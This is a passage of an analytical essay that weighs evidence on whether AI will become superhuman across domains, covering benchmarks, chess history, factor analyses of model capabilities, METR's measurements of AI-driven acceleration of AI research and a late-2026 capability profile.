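According to the essay, almost all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and a benchmark that didn't would struggle to become popular. A new diet fails those conditions badly, since anyone can invent one in a minute but it takes years to find out whether it is good for people. Domains like nutrition are therefore likely to be missing from both the list of successes and the tests that could reveal a failure. The "law" is a conjecture based on the history of deep learning, and the essay doesn't test it.

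Unfavourable domains can also become favourable. The essay notes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it, as programmers do when they write tests for code. Structural biologists did this for proteins over several decades. Under the restricted hypothesis, AI can therefore keep reaching new domains, but only as fast as people or AI systems can build archives and simulators for them.

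### Mukunda's argument from feedback

Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, bases a prediction on this pattern. He observes that AI has changed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, fields with plentiful data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Constant correction prevents small errors from building up. He compares this to the Wright brothers, who tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and beat Samuel Langley, even though Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful.

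Mukunda argues that people use intelligence first where feedback is fastest and clearest, so intelligence helps less with the problems that remain. His main example is curing cancer, which requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. He concludes that the power of intelligence is unlikely to keep climbing.

This is a good argument against expecting cures soon, but a weaker one against superhuman AI, because slow feedback holds people back too. Human cancer researchers also wait years for trial results, so an AI that consistently chose better trials than they did would be superhuman at planning cancer research, even if patients still had to wait for cures. Mukunda's historical evidence has the same limit. He cites a calculation that Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of the cost of building the atomic bomb, while 80% went to plants that produced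 uranium and plutonium. The physicists' need for factories doesn't rule out a machine that thinks better than they did.

Slow feedback would favour people if they learn more from each result than AI does. That is plausible, since AlphaFold learned from far more structures than any biologist could study closely. In a field that produces ten results a year, a system that needs thousands of examples would have to learn mostly from other sources.

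### Successes that don't quite fit the pattern

The best evidence against the restricted hypothesis would be a clear superhuman success in a domain with little data, slow feedback and no agreed score. None of the successes in proteins, weather, physics or games met all three conditions, but several met one.

AI ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble on several measures when forecasting record-breaking heat, despite having few or no examples of such heat to learn from. OpenAI's agents had no earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem to imitate. Games of chance provide noisy feedback, because a good move can still lose. Even so, *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) includes backgammon and poker among the games in which programs gradually improved through the human range. A computer can play so many games that the luck averages out.

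In each case, people could still check the result by a method they all accepted. A thermometer shows whether a heat record was broken, proof-checking software can check each step of a proof, and the rules of poker determine who wins the chips. So AI may be able to succeed without close precedents or reliable feedback from a single attempt, but we have no comparable evidence that it can succeed without clear scoring.

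That may be because people can't recognise a superhuman performance without clear scoring. Suppose a machine gave better advice about raising children than any person could. The benefits might take 20 years to appear, and families would disagree about what counted as a benefit, so nobody could demonstrate that the machine was superhuman.

The two-hypothesis example can account for successes that go unnoticed. If people notice every success, seeing none in an unfavourable domain multiplies the odds for the broad hypothesis by 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. If they notice only one success in six, the probability of seeing none is 0.9 under the broad hypothesis and about 0.98 under the restricted one, so the odds barely change. The lack of clear wins in unfavourable domains is therefore only modest evidence that AI can't succeed there.

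### Counting the failures nobody reported

Estimating how often AI succeeds requires knowing how often it fails, but researchers have less reason to publish failures. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism* reviews research that uses machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow and related problems faster than standard numerical methods, while remaining sufficiently accurate. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) used a weak one for the comparison. The review also found widespread signs that negative results go unreported.

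In Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, Nick McGreivy, who co-wrote the review, describes switching from plasma physics to machine learning in 2018, as a doctoral student at Princeton. He tried to build on results that had impressed him and found that the methods performed much worse than advertised. His account covers one field, and the share of inflated claims may be lower elsewhere. AlphaFold and the leading weather models were tested against stronger competitors.

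Leaving out failures can reverse a conclusion. In the two-hypothesis example, successes in two unfavourable domains raised the probability of the broad hypothesis from 10% to 80%. If the same researchers had also failed in four other such domains, the probability would be only 14%. A fifth failure would reduce it to about 6%, below the original 10%. Someone who hears only about the two successes can't tell these situations apart.

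Contests like CASP solve part of the problem, because the organisers set the tasks and score every entry. Outside contests, researchers could register each attempt before it begins, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. They would state the domain, the human standard they hope to beat and a date by which they will report. For older work, funding agencies could follow up every grant whose applicants promised to outperform experts with AI.

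Even a complete register would need careful interpretation. A company may abandon a project because it ran out of money or interest, which is not evidence about what AI can do. A failure with 2015 methods is also weak evidence about 2026 methods, so the register would have to record the method as well as the outcome.

### Chess and the prediction of 1979

The history of computer chess shows how badly people can misjudge what a domain requires. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that a program might one day beat anyone at chess, but that it would have general intelligence and a temperament to match, so it might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry.

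In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis quotes this prediction and calls it thoroughly disproved. He was writing after IBM's Deep Blue had lost its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but had shown that it could beat almost anyone else. He points out that the program couldn't explain what checkmate is, or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It could only produce an extraordinarily good next move. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in their 1997 rematch.

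Hofstadter inferred that because people use general intelligence to play chess, a machine would need it too, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't. This weakens the inductive argument, because mastering a domain that seems to need general intelligence may be no evidence of a machine's other abilities.

Hofstadter suggested that chess needed real understanding, and he was wrong. His mistake weakens a common reply to the inductive argument, because sceptics often say the same about the remaining domains. If people are poor judges of what a task requires, narrow systems may be able to reach more of those domains than we expect.

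Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue by stepping back from the game, finding its weaknesses and exploiting them. Davis still thinks Hofstadter was right on a deeper point, that a reasoner who can abstract in this way is immeasurably more creative and adaptable than one who can't, even if a later program wins at chess. KataGo's losses to a person who had studied its games give this view some support.

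Defenders of AI reply that sceptics keep moving the standard. They could cite Hofstadter, who once expected that only a generally intelligent program could master chess. In a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he responds "so what?" to the success of Deep Blue, a narrow program. He says its chess offers no insight into how people play or how Kasparov sees the board.

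The complaint is partly fair. If losing at chess would have counted as evidence that machines lack general intelligence, then winning must be at least weak evidence that they have it. A sceptic who counts only the failures can never be proved wrong. But it is reasonable to change a standard after learning how a program works. Hofstadter had expected a chess champion to be generally intelligent, and when he saw one that wasn't, he had good reason to stop using chess as a test. He had also long cared mainly about how minds work, so the profile may show a consistent interest rather than an excuse.

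Both sides could avoid this dispute by committing themselves before anyone knows the result. A sceptic can name a domain, say how a machine would have to succeed in it, and state how much a success would change their mind. Marcus did part of this in his bet with Brundage.

### How slowly narrow AI crossed the human range

The inductive argument gives no dates for when AI will surpass humans in the remaining domains. One way to estimate them is to look at how long AI took to go from beginner level to the level of the best human in domains where it has already succeeded. The research group AI Impacts (2020) collected several histories of this progress.

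| Task | Range crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to superhuman | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |
| Draughts | beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
| ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs | untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

These times depend on the start and end points chosen. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts in 1957, when a program reportedly had an Elo rating of about 800, but warns that the early ratings are poorly sourced. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902, higher than any human before or since. Ending with Kasparov's defeat in 1997 would shorten the period to 40 years, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program is stronger overall. Grace's *Time for AI to cross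 the human performance range in Go* (2020) infers from expert guesses that programs had passed human beginners by 1987, and dates superhuman play to 2017.

The same progress can seem fast or slow depending on where the measurement starts. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) notes that in six months, Go programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. But professionals are already near the top of the human range, and programs had taken decades to reach that level. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which tried to extend this research, found that some programs have been tested only against experts, so nobody knows when they passed the average person.

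AI's slow progress to superhuman skill in past domains makes its present failures in others less discouraging, because chess programs in 1980 were also far below the world champion and later programs still surpassed the champion. It also suggests that the remaining domains could take a long time. Grace argued in 2015 that if skills improve gradually and at different times, combining many of them is unlikely to make general performance rise much faster.

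She also gave reasons why general AI might be different. The games are similar enough that they could all be exceptions. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time computing power doubled, so going from 800 to 2900 would take 35 to 70 doublings if nothing else improved. From a very rough calculation about brain size and intelligence, she suggested that people might gain about 300 points per doubling, which would reduce the number to seven. She was unsure whether AI would ever scale that well.

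These histories end in 2020, before general language models became widely used. Mukunda points out that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof only three years after saying its models were good at grade-school mathematics. If the proof is correct, AI took less time to go from grade-school exercises to a problem no mathematician had solved than chess programs usually needed to gain a few hundred Elo points. One proof doesn't establish that the models regularly outperform mathematicians, but it does make 30 or 50 years a poor default estimate for domains where answers are easy to check.

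## How success in a few domains could spread to the rest

Chess, Go and protein structure prediction each took years of separate work. If every remaining domain needed as much, a few successes would be weak evidence about the rest. They would be much stronger evidence if one underlying ability accounted for AI's performance in many domains, if one method worked in all of them, or if AI became good enough at AI research to develop superhuman systems for the other domains itself.

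### A shared ability

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability lies behind all of them. Psychologists look for such an ability with factor analysis, which tries to explain scores on many tests with a few hidden quantities, called factors. With one factor, the model is

x<sub>ij</sub> = a<sub>j</sub> g<sub>i</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

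Here x<sub>ij</sub> is person i's score on test j, g<sub>i</sub> is how much of the hidden ability that person has, a<sub>j</sub> is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and e<sub>ij</sub> is everything else that affects the score, including luck. When scores and ability are standardised, the ability explains a<sub>j</sub><sup>2</sup> of the variation in scores on test j. If a<sub>j</sub> is 0.9 for every test, the ability explains 81% of the variation in each test, and the correlation between any two tests is also 0.81.

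Researchers have done the same with language models in place of people. David Ilić's *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023) analysed two public leaderboards, one with 1,232 models and one with 88, and found a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variation in scores. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), a smaller study of 29 models on 27 tasks, found three factors instead: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) applied a related method, principal component analysis, to about 100 models and found that one component explained roughly 80% of the variation.

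A common factor this large need not be a common ability. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson pointed out that the same pattern would appear if minds had thousands of small, unrelated skills and each test used a large random selection of them. If each test used half the skills, any two tests would share enough to correlate at about 0.5. Dhar and colleagues trace current arguments about machine intelligence back to this dispute. They call the belief in a hidden ability "realism" and argue that a model's success on many tasks can be explained without it.

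With language models there is an obvious alternative explanation, which is scale. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have more of both. Similarly, large models have usually had more computing and more text than small ones, and both help with nearly every test. Suppose a law exam and a coding test have a correlation of 0.8 across models, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with the logarithm of the computing used in training. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, the correlation between the two tests would be only

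(0.8 − 0.85<sup>2</sup>) / (1 − 0.85<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 0.28

Shared training adds to the problem. Many models on public leaderboards are adapted copies of a few originals, so 1,232 entries provide far fewer independent observations than that.

If developers keep building larger models, it may not matter whether the factor is an ability or just scale, since scores rise together either way. The difference matters when a developer raises one score by other means, such as heavy training on mathematics, because if the factor is just scale, there is no reason to expect the other scores to rise too.

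The research organisation Epoch AI assumes a single dimension when it calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. In the underlying model, the expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because most models have taken some of the same tests as others, Epoch can place them all on one scale, including pairs with no test in common. Genewein and colleagues consider this "benchmark stitching" a sound basis for extrapolation. But an index that assumes one dimension can't show that there is only one. In a separate analysis in 2025, Epoch looked for a second and found a pattern it nicknamed "Claudiness". After allowing for general capability, the Claude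 models made by the company Anthropic did relatively well on long tasks with tools and relatively badly on images and mathematics.

Dhar and his or her co-authors offer a more direct challenge.

Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on the ARC puzzles, which many people treat as a test of intelligence, with their standing on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Models with higher ARC scores were not reliably more popular. This is weak evidence against a single ability, because votes reflect taste as well as competence, and because correlations shrink when a comparison includes only models that are close in ability.

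These studies don't apply to AlphaFold, because factor analysis needs many systems that have taken the same tests, and AlphaFold can't take a law exam. It belongs with an older kind of AI in which progress in one field did little to predict progress in another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that nobody looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 could have predicted that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

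A common factor also describes how models rank against each other, not how they compare with people. The best model at mathematics could also be the best at planning a hospital's budget and still be worse at it than a competent manager. So even if models' scores were perfectly correlated across domains, a superhuman result in one domain wouldn't imply superhuman results in the others.

Researchers could test whether a shared ability underlies performance across domains by comparing models trained with similar amounts of computing. They would estimate each model's general factor from existing benchmarks, then use it to predict the model's score in a domain that none of those benchmarks covers. Accurate predictions would support a shared ability, but if the factor predicted the new scores no better than computing alone, it would probably just reflect scale.

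### A reusable method

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) is the standard example of a method that worked in more than one domain. It learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Like KataGo, it combined a neural network with a search through possible moves. The method hardly changed between games, and AlphaZero beat the strongest program DeepMind tested it against in each one.

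AlphaZero showed that a superhuman chess player doesn't need human expertise in chess. DeepMind used the same method for each game but trained a separate network, so the chess network couldn't play Go. Unlike most work, these games have exact rules, a board both players can see in full, and a definite result, and a computer can easily play millions of them. The method's success across these games is therefore less surprising than success in domains without those features would be.

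Success could spread further in language models, because a single network learns many domains. Developers now train these models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where software can check the answers. If this training teaches a general skill, such as breaking a problem into steps or noticing a mistake, the models should also improve in domains where software can't check the answers.

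Experiments partly support the idea that gains in one domain spread to others. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), from the company Cohere, compared small models whose initial training included computer code with models initially trained only on ordinary text. Including code improved scores by up to 8.2% on reasoning in ordinary language and up to 4.2% on general knowledge. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that improved at mathematics gained little in other domains.

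The same study then compared two ways of training one model on mathematics. Training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other tasks, while the gains from reinforcement learning carried over much better. So the training method seems to matter as well as the subject. But most of the other domains in the study, such as science questions and coding, also had checkable answers.

Researchers need a common unit to compare progress in different domains. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. Second Thoughts explains that METR used this measure to combine tests ranging from software steps that take a few seconds to research problems that take eight hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

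In July 2025, METR compared horizons across domains. For mathematics contests, science questions and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling much more slowly, about every 20 months.

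The growth rates are similar, as would be expected if the same methods worked in several domains from different starting points. A gap of 40 to 100 times is five to seven doublings, or about two years at four months each. On that reading, AI was behind at screen use but could still catch up. Self-driving has improved more slowly, which suggests that physical tasks may not follow the same pattern, although this evidence comes from only one company's system and a different kind of software.

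These comparisons mostly leave out work that requires judgement. METR added tasks of this kind in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its measurements of publicly available models. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

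Meanwhile, progress on checkable tasks continued. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, puts the recent doubling time for software tasks at three to four months, compared with about seven months over the period since 2019. He also reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others have since verified the proof.

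Transfer from mathematics and code to judgement therefore looks weak so far, but these results don't show that it is absent. Two tasks are a small sample, and models could have improved at both without yet producing anything useful. A design that improves from terrible to mediocre still scores zero if it is judged only on whether METR would use it. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised by the result but said that much more work is needed.

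A cleaner experiment would give one of two copies of a model extra reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone. Experts would then grade both copies' work in domains chosen beforehand, such as research proposals or management decisions, without knowing which copy had produced it. If the extra training improved these grades about as much as it improved test scores, its benefits would carry over to domains outside the training. If the copies tied in most of these domains even though one was far better at mathematics, more successes in mathematics would be little evidence about the rest.

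### Good's argument from machine design

The third way for success to spread is for machines to design better machines, which requires neither a common ability nor direct transfer. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

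Good was explaining how a machine that is already superhuman in every domain could improve further. But the process could start earlier. If AI became superhuman at AI research alone, it could build the systems that master the other domains, so that one success would matter more than hundreds elsewhere.

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) defends a strong form of this argument. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, previously thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thinks this will compress so much progress into one year that AI will equal or exceed the best experts in every field by 2030.

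Williams's main evidence is the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Professional forecasters underestimated this progress. He notes that in a 2022 tournament, a group with strong track records put the chance of a gold-medal score by 2025 at only 2.3%.

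Patel quotes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want proofs that help them understand, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a new training method produces better models and don't need a theory of why. Trying thousands of plausible ideas and combining results from neighbouring fields would therefore serve the companies very well. As an example, he cites an AI researcher's claim that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because much of what it needed already existed.

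The comparison between the two fields is persuasive up to a point. AI research is a favourable domain, but its feedback is slower and more expensive. A program can check a proof almost immediately, whereas a training recipe that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

### How much AI has sped up AI research

The best evidence comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing staff and examining internal data, including test results for unreleased models. They concluded, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's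 own version of the ECI, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts METR's rough estimate at 80%. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025.

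Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others speed up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR needs Anthropic's permission for its access.

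METR's record makes its judgement somewhat more credible. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey about automated research, which it considered poor evidence. In the autumn it again gave little weight to staff guesses about how much their own work had sped up, which ran as high as 12 times, as Infobae reports. According to thezvi, the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

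The figures could also have other explanations. Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only one such input, computing power for training, and acknowledged that Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was. The index also relies on tasks that are easy to check, so a doubling there may not mean a doubling in everything.

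A separate calculation gives a similar size of effect. Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimates what this means for research. If coding once took half of a researcher's time and the rest of the job hasn't sped up, a standard economic formula gives

researcher output = 8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8 times as much

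But research also needs computing for experiments, and that did not grow because of AI. With a suggested weight of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing, the overall speed-up is

2.83<sup>0.55</sup> ≈ 1.8 times

So eight times as much code speeds up research by less than a factor of two. The estimate falls further if AI writes longer programs for the same job, or if researchers now write code that wasn't worth writing before. It rises if AI also helps with the rest of their work. Kwa says some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

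OpenAI's agents help with some parts of its research more than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The company says humans are still central to its research.

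Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from such data by requiring 80% reliability. He calculates that agents can meet that standard on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on benchmark scores predict lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. The rest suggests that real research is messier than the tests.

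Both sets of figures can be right. An agent that fails half the time is very useful to a researcher who can quickly recognise a bad result, but it could not run a laboratory unsupervised. The evidence shows AI making human researchers faster, which is far short of replacing them. McCandlish says METR itself concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

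### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Good's explosion requires more than a faster pace. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. In a simplified version, suppose a 1% improvement in AI raises labour by a%, 1% more labour raises effort by b%, and 1% more effort improves AI by c%. Each round of improvement is then a × b × c times as large as the one before.

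If a × b × c is 0.5, the rounds shrink and add up to twice the first improvement (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If it is 0.9, they add up to ten times the first. Each round exceeds the last only if the product is above 1. If b is 0.55, the weight for labour in Kwa's calculation, a × c would have to be more than about 1.8 for the loop to sustain itself with a fixed supply of computing.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. METR's finding two months later is compatible with this, because research also speeds up when each improvement leads to a smaller one. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than he used to, but he is only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow.

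The main objection is to the middle step. However many AI researchers a company has, they must share its chips, and some ideas can only be shown to work in large training runs. Davidson argues that a doubled pace rules out the view that scarce computing makes extra labour almost useless. But a computing shortage could still begin later, after AI has made labour abundant. METR saw no sign of a serious limit from computing, data or algorithms in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible limits changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

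If the loop did become self-sustaining, growth could be faster than exponential. Suppose capability doubled in 12 months, then in six, then in three, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, which is impossible in practice. Genewein and colleagues call this pattern hyperbolic growth and point out that in finite systems, frictions usually slow it long before the mathematical limit, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows whether the curve for AI research would flatten far above human ability or not much beyond today's AI.

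### From AI research to everything else

Even if AI systems succeed in improving AI, the gains might come mainly where AI is already strong. Automated researchers need a score to judge which of two models is better, and the available scores come mostly from mathematics, code and other checkable work. A company could double its rate of progress on such tasks every few months and still learn little about whether its models were getting better at diplomacy.

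Slow feedback, as in trials of cancer treatments, is another limit that more research can't simply remove. Superhuman AI researchers could help by inventing systems that learn more from each result. People become competent in many fields from far fewer examples than today's models need, so such learning is possible. Patel's conclusion about every field depends on automated research producing systems that can do something similar, and the record in mathematics is little guide to how hard that would be.

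Two measurements would do much to settle the question. The first is the pace of AI progress compared with the growth of computing. If AI takes over more of the research and progress keeps accelerating while computing grows at a steady rate, the feedback loop is strengthening. If progress falls back towards its old rate despite much more AI labour, experiments or data have become the limit. The second is progress on work that can't easily be checked. METR could repeat its judgement tasks every few months, with new questions each time. If scores on them began to climb soon after AI research accelerated, success in one domain would be spreading to others, as Patel expects. If benchmark scores rose twice as fast for several years and METR's staff still found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, success in AI research would have remained narrow.

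## Whether today's general models meet any of the thresholds

OpenAI says that AGI has probably begun to arrive, and at least one prominent commentator says that superintelligence is already here. Checking these claims requires a threshold and a capability profile, which lists how well the best general models do in each domain, to compare with it.

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the releases of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Outsiders have had only weeks to test these newest models, so some of the best evidence still concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September.

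### The profile in December 2026

Developers supply many of the available figures. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores for mathematics, science and computer security, and TecAdmin repeats Anthropic's results for its latest model. Among outside testers, ARC Prize reports on unfamiliar puzzle games in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested professional work in eleven fields in *GDPx*. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a conversation test, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* mentions a factory trial. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, reports a mathematical result.

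| Task | Best result | Model | Human comparator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing as human in conversation | judges chose it as the human 73% of the time | GPT-4.5 | real people in the same test, who did worse | Johnson |
| Open mathematical problems | disproved the Jacobian conjecture | unnamed AI model | mathematicians, over 87 years | Noahpinion |
| Learning unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup | GPT-6 Astra | median player who finished each level | ARC Prize |
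| Scoring philosophical arguments | worse than people | public models in late 2026 | people doing the same task | METR |
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra | none given | OpenAI, developer |
| Expert exam questions, with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 74.2% | Fable 5.2 | none given | Anthropic, developer |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 64.6% | GPT-6 Astra | none given | OpenAI, developer |
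| Computer security (ExploitBench) | 100% | GPT-6 Astra | none given | OpenAI, developer |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 89.3% | Fable 5.2 | none given | Anthropic, developer |
| Office workflows (AutomationBench) | 53.9% | Gemini 4 Carbon | none given | Anthropic, a rival developer |
| Professional work (GDPx) | 12% | best model on 2 November | none given | Kan and colleagues |
| Sorting parts on a car production line | 96% | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | none given | PYMNTS |

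Half of these results come from AI developers, whose figures can change. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI changed five scores after its September announcement. OpenAI first gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a FrontierMath score of 87.8%, then 78%, and finally 83%. It said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the test conditions. The AutomationBench figure is more credible than most because Anthropic reported it, and it shows a competitor beating Anthropic's own model.

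Mathematics provides the strongest results, because models have solved problems that mathematicians had long worked on. Besides the Jacobian conjecture and the Navier–Stokes claim, OpenAI reports progress on the gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and a proof that GPT-6 Astra helped produce reduced it to 186. The second reduction is much larger, although Astra may not have made it alone.

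AI's progress on the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős is weaker evidence of superhuman ability than the number solved suggests. According to Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, AI tools helped move about 100 of the roughly 1,179 problems onto the solved list within months. The tools mostly helped by finding relevant results that people had already published, though in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input. Many of these problems had received serious effort from only a few mathematicians, so solving one doesn't mean outperforming the whole profession.

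A perfect score can also exaggerate a model's ability. OpenAI worried that ExploitBench's older software flaws might have been in GPT-6 Astra's training data, so it built a second test using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it. The newer flaws may simply have been harder, since the previous model's score fell more steeply.

GDPx's low scores, by contrast, may make models seem weaker than they are. Its 206 tasks include chip design, law and finance, and even specialists might find them very difficult. If specialists scored 8%, a model that scored 12% would be ahead of them. Kan and his co-authors chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable and left out government, real estate and insurance. That choice makes sense for tracking AI's commercial value but makes the test less useful for measuring breadth.

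The results also vary within a single field. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its best model for software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall but described it as bad at software engineering.

The evidence is weakest for physical work. A 96% success rate means about 40 failures in every 1,000 attempts, and we can't tell whether that is good without knowing the factory workers' failure rate. Gemini Robotics 2.5 is also a specialised robotics model, so its success doesn't show that a general language model could do the job.

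### Two scores on the same puzzle games

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and finish each level in few actions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished.

ARC Prize then ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what information it can retain. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, and the best score rose to 99.9%. At its maximum reasoning setting, Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96%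 of levels.

TNW points out that the harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued for preserving a model's reasoning. It showed an older model solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

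The Standard harness is better for comparing models because they all use the same interface. With it, Astra scored 62.7% and its predecessor 7.8%. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who can remember their reasoning from one move to the next without writing it down. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Neither score shows that Astra is better than the best human players, because the human baseline is a median.

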